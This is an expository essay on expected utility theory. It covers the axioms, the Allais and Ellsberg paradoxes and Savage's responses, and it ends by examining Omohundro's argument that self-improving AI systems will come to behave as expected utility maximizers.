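# From "rational agents ought to maximize expected utility" to "capable AI systems will"

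## Expected utility theory and three kinds of claim made with it

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It says to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A utility is a number for how much the chooser wants an outcome. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from a few conditions on preferences. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) extended the result to cases where the chooser is not given the probabilities. Economists have often used the theory to describe how people behave, while philosophers have mostly discussed it as an account of how people ought to choose.

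Since 2007, some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have also used the theory to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The step from how one ought to choose to what machines will do needs justification, but it is easy to miss because the formula is the same in both uses.

### The formula and the axioms

Suppose an option A can lead to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Writing u for the agent's utilities, its expected utility is

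EU(A) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a case that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. A lottery ticket pays 20,000 ducats with probability one half and otherwise nothing. It pays 10,000 ducats on average, so anyone who went by average money would choose it over 9,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that a rich man should choose the ticket and a pauper should take the 9,000 ducats, because each further ducat matters less to a person who already has many. Suppose the pauper's utilities are 0 for nothing, 8 for 9,000 ducats and 10 for 20,000 ducats. The ticket then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than the 8 for the certain 9,000 ducats. For the rich man, to whom these are all small sums, the utilities might be 0, 9 and 20, which gives the ticket an expected utility of 10,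 compared with 9 for the certain money.

Modern decision theorists derive an agent's utilities from its preferences among gambles. Suppose a traveler likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok somewhere in between. A theorist can offer the traveler a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveler is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 75%, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale, which is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative spacing is set by the agent's preferences and can change what the agent should do. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%. An agent who puts getting wet at 0, carrying an umbrella at 5 and walking dry without one at 10 should carry the umbrella, because leaving it at home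 has an expected utility of 4. An agent who ranks the outcomes in the same order but puts them at 2, 4 and 8 should leave it at home, because that has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for carrying it.

This procedure works only if the agent's preferences are coherent in the sense the axioms define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms.

1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who has no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and who is not indifferent either, breaks this axiom.
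2. Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. A buyer who prefers the second car to the first for its speed, the third to the second for its safety, and the first to the third for its looks, breaks it.
3. Continuity: if A is worst, C best and B in between, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. People who insist that they would never risk death for ten dollars still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
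4. Independence: a part common to two options should not affect the preference between them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

All four axioms are disputed. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires a person to have a view on every pair of options, and some find continuity unreasonable when one of the outcomes is catastrophic. Independence is the most disputed of the four.

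Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is some utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility by u. The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. An agent who satisfies the axioms therefore chooses as if maximizing expected utility. In Savage's version, the agent chooses among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. Instead of taking probabilities as given, his theorem derives from these choices both a utility function and a single set of probabilities that can represent the agent's beliefs.

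The "as if" is needed because neither theorem describes what goes on inside the agent, which need not calculate expected utilities or have the concept of probability. In this sense, an expected utility maximizer is any agent whose choices fit the formula. Several philosophers have gone further, arguing that the same preferences can also be described as those of an agent who fails to maximize expected utility and whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. So the theorems by themselves give no reason to think that the agent really has the beliefs and desires that the expected utility description assigns to it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) conclude that representation theorems cannot supply the foundation for decision theory, either as a description of agents or as a standard for them.

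The theorem also shows only that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the agent chooses as if maximizing expected utility. It doesn't show which agents satisfy them. The axioms apply to preferences over every lottery that can be built from the outcomes, including lotteries with other lotteries as prizes, which is far more than any person or machine ever reveals by choosing.

### The Allais gambles

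In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two choices (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*). Savage later published them with the amounts in dollars. The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
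| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4, and Savage's explanation is easy to sympathize with. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, and even a 1% risk of getting nothing seems too high to accept for a chance at a larger one. In the other choice, the chances of winning are nearly the same, 11% or 10%, so the bigger prize seems better. Savage himself chose 1 and 4 at first, though he later changed his mind.

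No utility function allows that pair of choices. Write u(2.5m), u(0.5m) and u(0) for the utilities of the three outcomes. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

u(0.5m) > 0.10·u(2.5m) + 0.89·u(0.5m) + 0.01·u(0)

and taking 0.89·u(0.5m) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(0.5m) > 0.10·u(2.5m) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10·u(2.5m) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(0.5m) + 0.89·u(0)

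and taking 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(2.5m) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(0.5m).

The two results contradict each other. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of u, not even that more money is better. Saying that the chooser is cautious, or that a second million means less than the first, therefore cannot reconcile choosing 1 and 4 with the formula. Bernoulli's pauper, by contrast, could fit the formula however cautious he was.

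The algebra shows only that the pair of choices conflicts with the four axioms taken together. To identify which axiom is responsible, Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, introduces an auxiliary lottery, which in Savage's dollars pays $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Gamble 2 is then an 11% chance of playing this lottery and an 89% chance of $500,000. Gamble 1 has the same 89% chance of $500,000, but its other 11% also pays $500,000. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as 1 and 2 respectively, except that the common 89% pays nothing. By independence, the common part should make no difference, so both choices should depend only on whether one prefers $500,000 for sure or the auxiliary lottery. Someone who prefers the sure money should pick 1 and 3, and someone who prefers the lottery should pick 2 and 4. Choosing 1 and 4 therefore violates independence.

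This reconstruction relies on the unstated assumption that an 11% chance of playing a further lottery is the same as the one-stage gamble with the same final odds. A person could in principle reject this assumption and keep independence. Allais instead thought that independence was wrong.

### A description, a standard and a forecast

What, then, has somebody shown by choosing 1 and 4? That depends on which claim the formula was supposed to support.

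Expected utility theory may serve as a description, on which people do choose as if they maximized expected utility. The Allais choices are plain counterevidence to this claim. In *Psychological Probabilities*, Savage wrote that the theory, taken this way, "must stand or fall on its experimental test", and added, with reference to von Neumann, that its psychological assumptions were naive enough that one should expect it to fail in many contexts. How much a failure matters depends on how accurate the theory was claimed to be. In his book Savage called the descriptive reading crude and shallow, but still thought it useful within limits, since physicists do not throw out a theory merely because it is not exactly true. Apparent violations can also be explained by redescribing the outcomes. A pilot who risks his life in a stunt for no visible gain seems to violate the theory, until one learns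 that he needs to convince his colleagues of his courage. Savage allowed such repairs but saw that, pushed far enough, they save the theory by making it tautological. As Mongin relates, decision theorists from about the late 1970s came to treat the Allais choices as a refutation of the description, and the choices helped to motivate rivals such as prospect theory, which economists and psychologists built to fit how people actually choose.

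A normative claim is about how people ought to choose, so people's failure to choose that way does not by itself refute it, just as mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility notes that the theory makes faulty predictions about many real choices, but that this does not settle whether people should follow it. Savage cared about the normative reading because he wanted the axioms chiefly to check his own decisions for consistency.

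Evidence can still bear on the normative claim, however. Savage held that anyone who, after thorough deliberation, keeps a pair of preferences that conflict with the sure-thing principle (his version of independence) must abandon or modify the principle. So a violation counts against the standard only if it survives scrutiny, but then it counts for a good deal. Allais was making this kind of argument. Mongin shows from the record of the Paris conference that Allais's target was the "rational man" and not the "real man". Allais claimed that very prudent people who understood probability would choose 1 and 4, and would be right to. Most later readers mistook his argument about rationality for an experiment on the public.

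A behavioral forecast is a claim about how some class of agents will in fact choose, so violations count against it, as they do against the descriptive claim. The descriptive claim covered people in general, whereas a forecast covers only agents with some property, such as being reflective or highly capable, and often adds a condition, such as having had time to think. Choices by agents outside the class are not direct evidence against the forecast. A prediction about advanced AI systems is therefore not refuted by people choosing 1 and 4, however many do so.

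Until capable AI systems exist and someone has observed their choices, there is no direct evidence for or against the forecast, so it rests entirely on whatever reason there is to expect such systems to obey the axioms. If its defenders call a system capable only once it obeys the axioms, then no observation could count against the forecast and it predicts nothing. When a person violates the independence axiom, Savage could call the choice a mistake and keep the axiom as a normative standard. The forecaster can't use this defense, because saying that a capable AI system has made such a mistake concedes that the forecast failed.

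### From "ought" to "will"

Savage's favorite comparison for the axioms was logic, which shows how much a standard can differ from a forecast. People ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If they did, he observed, anyone who accepted the axioms of mathematics would not need to study it and could state the ten-thousandth decimal of pi on demand. Mathematicians fall far short of this standard, but nobody concludes that the standard is wrong.

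The gap is at least as wide in decision theory. In Savage's framework, a person in principle makes a single choice of policy for their whole life, with every contingency foreseen. He thought this was "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand and said that people could not even plan a picnic that way. His remedy was to apply the theory to small, artificially isolated problems, though he admitted he had no sharp rule for isolating them. Lack of capacity is therefore one reason why agents who ought to satisfy the axioms may not. A more capable agent would have less of this trouble, which is presumably part of the appeal of the forecast for AI, but the number of possible contingencies grows so fast that some trouble would remain.

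Even an agent with enough capacity may not be able to reason its way to meeting a requirement of rationality just by knowing what the requirement is. Dietrich and colleagues take up the philosopher John Broome's complaint that many writers on rationality describe its requirements and stop there, as if knowing them were enough. The requirements of decision theory apply to combinations of preferences. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x violates transitivity, but transitivity does not determine which of the three preferences to give up. Similarly, a person who has chosen 1 and 4 in the Allais case can restore consistency by moving to 1 and 3 or to 2 and 4, and the axioms do not determine which. So even a forecaster who knew that an agent would repair its violation could not tell from the axioms alone what it would choose afterward.

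It can still be reasonable to predict what an agent will do from what it ought to do, and people do this all the time. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called this method the intentional strategy. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have and what it ought to do given them, and predicts that it will do that. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the facts require. Dennett thought that the method works on people almost all the time, and on some machines as well. For example, one can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if doing so would lead to the loss of its rook.

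Successes like these are evidence that "ought" can be a guide to "will", but they are weaker evidence for the four axioms. To predict the chess machine's moves, we need to assume only that it looks ahead and avoids losing pieces, and we can assume even less to predict that a thirsty person will go to the fridge. A person who chose Gambles 1 and 4 would be just as easy to predict in such cases. Dennett also treated the strategy's success as a matter of fact about each system, to be found out by trying it. In the chess case, the prediction works because engineers built the machine to win.

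That last fact is an example of a bridge premise, which any argument from "ought" to "will" needs. The full argument makes three claims. First, agents ought to satisfy the axioms. Second, agents of a certain class, in certain conditions, will come to satisfy them. Third, by the representation theorem, those agents will choose as if maximizing expected utility. Decision theorists have argued for the first claim, and the theorem justifies the step from the second to the third, but neither supports the second claim, on which the forecast depends entirely. The bridge premise is the further assumption that makes the second claim credible. It is an empirical assumption about what changes agents and in which direction, so it can be false even if the axioms are flawless as a standard.

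Some forecasts that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility don't depend on whether rational agents ought to. On the loss route, the bridge premise is that violating the axioms wastes resources, so learning, selection or self-modification removes the violations. This forecast could hold even if the axioms were worthless as a standard of rationality, provided that the losses were real and some process responded to them. On the design route, the premise is that builders treat the axioms as a specification and make systems that meet it, so the forecast depends on whether builders want such a system and know how to make one. The axioms' standing as a norm matters much only on the reflection route, where the agent itself is supposed to see its violations and remove them, because it has to find the axioms convincing.

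Writers first applied the reflection route to people. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, attributed it to those who had proposed the axioms. He wrote that they tended to hope people would obey the axioms at least roughly and most of the time, "because that is the way they would want to behave". At the least, they expected obedience from people who took plenty of time to reflect in light of the axioms. This forecast has a stated class and condition, and an explicit bridge premise that people want to conform and reflection lets them.

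Ellsberg doubted that expected utility theory held everywhere. In his example, one urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds exactly 50 of each. Judging by the many answers he collected informally, most people would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, and they have the same preference when betting on black. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. One could infer that the theory's axioms are unacceptable as rules for such cases, which Ellsberg expected to be Savage's main interest, or that they fail to predict what people choose on reflection, which interested Ellsberg more. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa favored a third inference, that people need more training. Ellsberg himself contended that in such situations many otherwise reasonable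 people neither obey the axioms nor, after thinking about it, wish to.

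## Savage's answer to Allais: a standard for correcting one's own choices

Savage had faced a challenge like Ellsberg's before, over Allais's gambles. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described how he himself had made the pair of choices that violates the axioms, then thought it over and changed his mind. Anyone who expects reflective agents to remove their violations can cite him as an example.

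### Paris, May 1952

Allais put his question over lunch during a conference on risk, which the French research agency CNRS held in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Most of the American participants defended expected utility theory there, while Allais and two French colleagues attacked it. Savage and Allais had already been writing to each other for some months. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, traces the exchange to a letter of December 1951, in which Savage seems to have asked Allais for comments on his book manuscript. A long letter from Savage in March 1953 more or less ended the correspondence, without agreement.

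Mongin finds little support in the proceedings for a story some decision theorists tell, in which the Americans believed that the theory described how people choose and fell back on saying that it described how people ought to choose after Allais showed they were wrong. Early in the conference the economist Jacob Marschak said that the theory was "too rigid" as a description and defensible as it stood only as a norm. Paul Samuelson, another economist, called it "rather insignificant" as an account of real people's behavior. Only Milton Friedman made a sustained attempt to steer the debate toward facts about behavior. Savage had written a bluntly empirical paper with Friedman in 1948, but in Paris he presented his axioms as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene".

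That phrase is a claim about what people want. Over lunch, Allais asked Savage a question that tested Savage's claim on Savage himself. He immediately gave an answer that violated the axioms, and then had to work out whether he would violate them deliberately.

### The hundred tickets

Savage analyzed Allais's gambles by imagining a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, each equally likely to be drawn, and assigning prizes to the tickets so that every gamble kept its original odds.

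| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other, and so do Gambles 3 and 4, so Savage's choice in either pair makes no difference. He therefore looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 is the same as Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is the same as Gamble 2. Both of Allais's choices then depend on whether one would give up an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage thought this conclusion had "a claim to universality, or objectivity". The answer was a matter of taste, and he preferred the gift. So he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, as before, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, which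 reversed his first reaction.

Savage was applying the sure-thing principle, which he had introduced earlier in the book with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win. Likewise, Savage would prefer Gamble 3 if he knew that the winning ticket was one of the first eleven, and would be indifferent if he knew that it was one of the others. So he should prefer Gamble 3 without knowing which ticket will win.

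Savage wrote that it seemed to him that in reversing this preference he had "corrected an error." He saw that a preference in one sense can't be in error, because it is entirely subjective, so he tried to explain what he meant with an example that involves no uncertainty. In it, a man wants a car that costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 if the dealer adds a radio. The extra cost seems tiny to him, so he is inclined to take the radio. Then he asks himself whether he would pay $93.85 to put one in a car that was already his. He is sure he wouldn't, and concludes that his first inclination was a mistake.

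The example is persuasive, but it could equally support the opposite conclusion. Dietrich and colleagues point out that both cases probably involve the same quirk of perception: a difference between large quantities looks smaller than the same difference between small ones. $93.85 looks negligible next to a price of two thousand dollars, and a 90% chance of getting nothing looks much like an 89% chance, while a 1% chance looks very different from no chance at all. This explains why the man's two attitudes to the radio conflict, but not which one is mistaken. Savage assumed without argument that the man is careless with money when buying a car, but he may instead be too tight with it when buying a radio.

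In 1972 the economist Ole Hagen raised a more technical objection, that the table is only one of many ways to assign the prizes to tickets. Gamble 4 could pay its $2,500,000 on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. Its odds would be the same, but Gambles 3 and 4 would now pay the same amount only on tickets 12 to 90, and crossing those out would no longer leave the same choice as in the first pair. Mongin calls Savage's argument specious for this reason, which seems too harsh. Anyone who thinks that only the prizes and their odds matter must be indifferent between the two versions of Gamble 4, and so must rank both the same way against Gamble 3. For such a person, one arrangement that makes the two choices match is enough. But Hagen's objection does show that Savage's argument needs the premise that only prizes and odds matter, which isn't in the table.

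Allais objected to the crossing out itself. Samuelson had given the conference a similar argument for independence, and Allais replied that Samuelson was confusing the situation after the draw with the situation before it. Before the draw, the other 89 tickets are part of what one is choosing. A prudent person may value eleven chances of $500,000 more when they complete a certainty than when they stand alone. As Mongin reconstructs his position, Allais required a rational person only to rank options in a consistent order, to use the objective odds where they are available, and to prefer a gamble that gives a better chance of reaching every level of prize. Choosing Gambles 1 and 4 violates none of these requirements, so on this view a rational person could understand Savage's table and still keep both choices.

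### A standard and a prediction

Savage's reply, usually read as a defense of a norm, makes two claims: that the axioms are the right standard for choice, and that reasonable people who see that they have violated the axioms will want to conform and will do so. The first could be true even if nobody ever acted on it. The second is a conditional prediction, and people who understand the argument but keep their choices count against it. This prediction is the bridge premise of the reflection route, applied to human beings.

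The two are easy to confuse because an appeal to reflection supports both. A theorist who is asked why rationality requires the sure-thing principle can't derive it from anything much more obvious, and so points out that people accept it when they think about it. Savage wrote that someone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the situations where it seems to lead them astray, and decide in each case whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. He added that deduction would usually be of little help. On this account, reflection could lead someone to accept or reject what the theory implies. But he had also told the Paris conference that nobody would want to violate the axioms on purpose, which amounts to predicting that reflection would favor the theory.

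Marschak had stressed the distinction between the descriptive and normative uses of the theory as early as 1950. This distinction supports only the claim that rational agents ought to maximize expected utility. It protects the theory from the observation that people often choose otherwise, but gives no reason to think they will stop.

Howard Raiffa went further in a 1961 reply to Ellsberg, which Zappia (2021) describes in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*. Raiffa had tried versions of Ellsberg's urn problems on his own subjects and agreed that many of them broke the axioms. He found that people often made no effort to think deliberately when the uncertainties were cloudy, and he concluded that they needed teaching. He then set out the problems in a rearranged table, much as Savage had done with Allais's gambles, and reported that subjects who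 had been inclined to violate the axioms now chose consistently.

This is evidence for the conditional prediction, since people did change their choices to fit the theory. But Raiffa gave his subjects both a chance to think again and a new description of the problem. Ellsberg complained in his doctoral thesis that the new description left out significant information from the original. If he was right, some of Raiffa's subjects may have been answering a different question rather than correcting their answer to the original one.

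Savage himself is an awkward case for the prediction. Ellsberg reported that when he tested Savage on the urns in February 1958, Savage was among those who violated the axioms deliberately. Zappia found no denial of this in Savage's correspondence, even in private letters to his ally Bruno de Finetti. Silence is weak evidence, and nobody recorded how long Savage thought about the urns. Still, he had published a detailed account of correcting himself over Allais's gambles and apparently had no similar account for the urns. By his own rule, a person who keeps such preferences after thorough deliberation has to abandon or modify the principle. Zappia reads the letters as showing that Savage was willing to consider a revision, but only if somebody presented a formally worked out alternative, which neither Ellsberg nor his fellow critic William Fellner had.

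The same prediction appears in the 1979 paper in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory. That paper did more than any other to persuade economists that expected utility theory fails as a description of how people choose. Dietrich and colleagues point to a passage in it about the "normatively unacceptable consequences" of the departures from expected utility that prospect theory allows. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that such anomalies are "normally corrected by the decision maker" once he realizes they are there. They expected the anomalies to persist where the decision maker has no opportunity to discover that he might be breaking "decision rules that he wishes to obey". So even the leading critics of expected utility theory as a description seemed to agree with Savage about what happens after reflection.

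It is less clear that they agreed with him about Allais's gambles. The anomalies they listed were inconsistencies, intransitivities and violations of dominance (choosing a plainly worse option). Someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 can have transitive preferences and never choose a plainly worse option, which is why Allais could accept both requirements. Unless "inconsistencies" includes violations of independence, they predicted that people will correct what almost everyone regards as mistakes, but did not say what people will do about independence, the axiom in dispute. They also assumed that the decision maker wants to obey the rules, which Allais and Ellsberg denied.

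### Whether one would keep the choice

If the standard and the prediction depend on each other this much, one could define the standard by the prediction. Gilboa (2010) does roughly that in *Questions in Decision Theory*. He calls a way of behaving rational for a given person if the person does not wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it that contains no new facts. A gambler who regrets a bet because it lost may still have been rational, since the loss is a new fact. A person with circular preferences was irrational if they regret them as soon as a theorist points out the circle. By this test, Savage's choice of Gamble 4 was irrational because he wished to change it when he saw the table, while someone who studies the same table and keeps Gambles 1 and 4 is rational.

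Gilboa wants the test to help decision theorists decide what to do about an elegant theory when each of its axioms fails in experiments. He recalls that Tversky used to boast that he could design an experiment to refute any axiom he was given. Theorists can change the theory to fit what people do, or they can "preach" it and try to change what people do. Preaching makes sense if people want to revise their choices after hearing the explanation. If they don't, the theory has failed as a norm as well as a description, and the theorists should change it.

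Whether an axiom is rational is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ with education, profession or culture. Most theorists, for example, think transitivity is more fundamental than independence. Gilboa agrees that this is the usual view but says evidence should settle the question, not "hard thinking by the blackboard".

Savage would probably have rejected Gilboa's view that a principle is not a requirement of rationality for people who reject it after careful thought. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage saw the sure-thing principle as something like a rule of logic, and that he felt bound to give it up only if his own considered preferences went against it. He could go on recommending it to people who had thought about it just as carefully and rejected it. So when a prediction of conformity fails, Gilboa gives up the norm for the people concerned, whereas Savage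 gives up only the prediction. Savage's position is more stable as a defense of the axioms, but correspondingly less useful for predicting how people will choose.

Gilboa himself points out a strange consequence of the test. Suppose A and B both make the Allais choices, and a theorist explains independence to them. A understands and wishes to change her choice, while B doesn't follow the explanation. By the definition, A was irrational and B was rational. This is tolerable if the aim is to find out where teaching would work, but it means that "rational" here can't be a synonym for "capable". A more capable reasoner is less likely to pass the test through incomprehension, so its judgment of an axiom would be more interesting, but the definition doesn't indicate whether it would accept the axiom. Gilboa also warns that the test is hard to apply to organizations, animals and computer programs,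 because it requires talking to the decision maker and measuring regret or discomfort, not just observing choices.

### Which preference to give up

Gilboa's test covers only whether people change their choices. Savage described fairly fully how he changed his own, and Dietrich and colleagues divide his account into four stages.

1. Savage begins with a preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, which he formed on seeing the prizes and odds as Allais gave them.
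2. He turns to the ticket table. Supposing that the winner is one of tickets 1 to 11, he finds that he would rather have Gamble 3. Supposing that it is one of the others, he is indifferent. He also believes that tickets 1 to 11 have a real chance.
3. He puts these together and concludes that he would rather have Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.
4. He now has two opposite preferences about the same pair of gambles, and the older one disappears.

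Only the third stage is reasoning in the sense that matters to John Broome, who doubted that people can reason their way to meeting a requirement just because they know about it. This doubt doesn't apply to Savage's argument, because he reasons about the gambles themselves, using a rule that seems right to him, and the preference for Gamble 3 is his conclusion. He never reasons from the thought that rationality requires that preference. Dietrich and colleagues count this as a success for the reflection route because it shows one way a person can go from violating an axiom to satisfying it.

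The second and fourth stages are more things that happen to Savage than things he does. The preference for Gamble 3 in the second stage is a gut reaction, like the preference for Gamble 4. And on Broome's account, reasoning can produce a new attitude but can't remove an old one. Savage described something similar when writing about circular preferences. He felt uncomfortable when he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, and when he looked at the three preferences side by side, he found that at least one of them was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

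Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's new preference for Gamble 3 replaced his preference for Gamble 4 because he approved of the table as a way of looking at the problem. That is hardly surprising, since his whole theory is about acts that have consequences in different states of the world, and the table has exactly that form. The argument for Gamble 3 doesn't explain the change by itself, because one of its premises was a gut reaction, and a conclusion is no more secure than its premises. Nor had Savage made an ordinary mistake when he chose Gamble 4. A person who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853 is wrong by their own standards, and will see it on redoing the sum. Savage had read the prizes and odds correctly, and nothing suggests that he acted against his better judgment.

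Other people may not share his approval. Someone with no training in decision theory might follow Savage through the first three stages, agree with every step, and also end up with two opposite preferences. She might then drop the one for Gamble 3 and decide that the sure-thing principle had misled her. Or she might drop the one for Gamble 4 but find that it returns when she looks at the odds again. Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices.

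She cannot use the axiom to decide between the two repairs, since Gambles 1 and 3 would satisfy it as well as Gambles 2 and 4, and either pair would fit the expected utility formula. But the repairs imply different attitudes to risk. On a scale where nothing has utility 0 and $2,500,000 has utility 1, choosing Gambles 1 and 3 means that the utility of $500,000 must be above 10/11, or about 0.909, so she should turn down a 90% chance of $2,500,000 to keep a sure $500,000. If she chooses Gambles 2 and 4 instead, it must be below 10/11, and she should give up the sure $500,000 for a 91% chance of the larger prize.

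Economists who want to protect people from their own mistakes face the same difficulty. They often treat a violated axiom as a sign that some error has distorted a person's true preferences, and they propose policies to correct for it. To do that, they need to know which preference contains the error, and Dietrich and colleagues find nothing in Savage's case that would identify it. They also leave open how Savage would have dealt with a violation of completeness, where a preference is missing and there is no conflict to notice.

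### Shafer's criticism

In *Savage Revisited* (1986), the statistician Glenn Shafer argues more generally that evidence about how people choose bears on Savage's normative argument, because the case for the postulates relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. By the 1980s psychologists had shown many times that people violate the postulates, but many people believed this was irrelevant to a normative argument. In Shafer's view, people construct their probabilities and preferences as they think about a problem, along with the "small world", the simplified set of possibilities within which they make their judgments. An expected utility analysis is then one argument among others. It compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be a good one.

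This objection is more fundamental than the complaint that people don't obey the axioms. If Savage had no settled preference between Gambles 3 and 4 before he drew up his table, then the table helped create the preference he thought it revealed. It would then be misleading to say that he corrected an error, and closer to the truth to say that he made up his mind.

A defender of Savage could answer that the theory doesn't need preferences to exist in advance. Savage says both that his businessman "finds" and that he "decides" that he would buy, and the sure-thing principle can apply to the preferences people end up with, however they reached them. This seems right, but it defends the principle only as a standard for finished preferences. It doesn't give people a reason to use a ticket table to form their preferences when another way of thinking about the problem seems better to them, and Shafer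 holds that sometimes another way is better.

The defender has a stronger reply for Allais's gambles, which are already a game of chance with stated prizes and odds. Comparing them to a lottery with numbered tickets takes almost no stretch, so if expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy, the analogy is about as close here as it can be. The businessman's case is different because the election has no stated odds. Ellsberg's urn, with its unknown mixture of red and black balls, lies somewhere in between, and there, as far as anyone can tell, Savage did not revise his choices.

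## The argument that capable AI systems will come to satisfy the axioms

Savage expected people to find the axioms convincing and therefore remove their violations. In 2007 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build self-improving software, argued that an AI system would also remove its violations if it aimed to avoid waste, even if it didn't find the axioms convincing.

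### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

Omohundro presented the argument at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* starts with the difficulty of predicting a system that can rewrite itself, since someone who understands today's version may not understand tomorrow's. He thought the economics of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage offered a solution. He granted that their rational agent, Homo economicus, is "not a very good model for human behavior", but said the theory would describe AI systems much better. So he was not claiming that the theory describes people well, a claim that experiments count against.

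Von Neumann and Savage had each begun with a list of conditions that, in their opinion, a rational person has to accept. Omohundro also thought it hard to argue that an AI system that "evolved in some complicated way" would necessarily obey any such list. He found it much more persuasive to argue that a system that disobeys will be worse off as a result, so he rebuilt the argument around what he called vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. The resources he had in mind were space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), which almost any goal requires.

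Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive around the bay and end up where it started, having wasted time and fuel. When outcomes are uncertain, such an agent can also be vulnerable to what Omohundro called Dutch bets, in which a bookmaker offers several bets that the agent willingly accepts but that together lose it money whatever the outcome. He thought these cases mattered more than the circular drive, especially when nobody knows the odds, as in a horse race. By his theorem, an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function for its preferences and probabilities for its beliefs. In the abstract of the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he also predicted that self-improvement would make systems converge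 on an architecture derived from von Neumann's work.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to the expected utility formula and contains nothing about losses. The claim that violating an axiom leads to losses needs a further argument. The two are easy to confuse, and Omohundro did so in a talk in March 2008, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He credited "the expected utility theorem" with showing that any agent must behave as if maximizing expected utility or else be open to exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that anyone has proved that violating the axioms has this consequence.

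### Looking ahead

Omohundro argued that people, who also dislike waste, fit the theory so badly because evolution removes irrationality only in situations that animals actually encounter. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If birds had evolved among such bumpers, he said, males that ignored them would have had more offspring than males that attacked them. A self-improving system would also consider situations it had never met, and would have an incentive to remove any vulnerability it found there.

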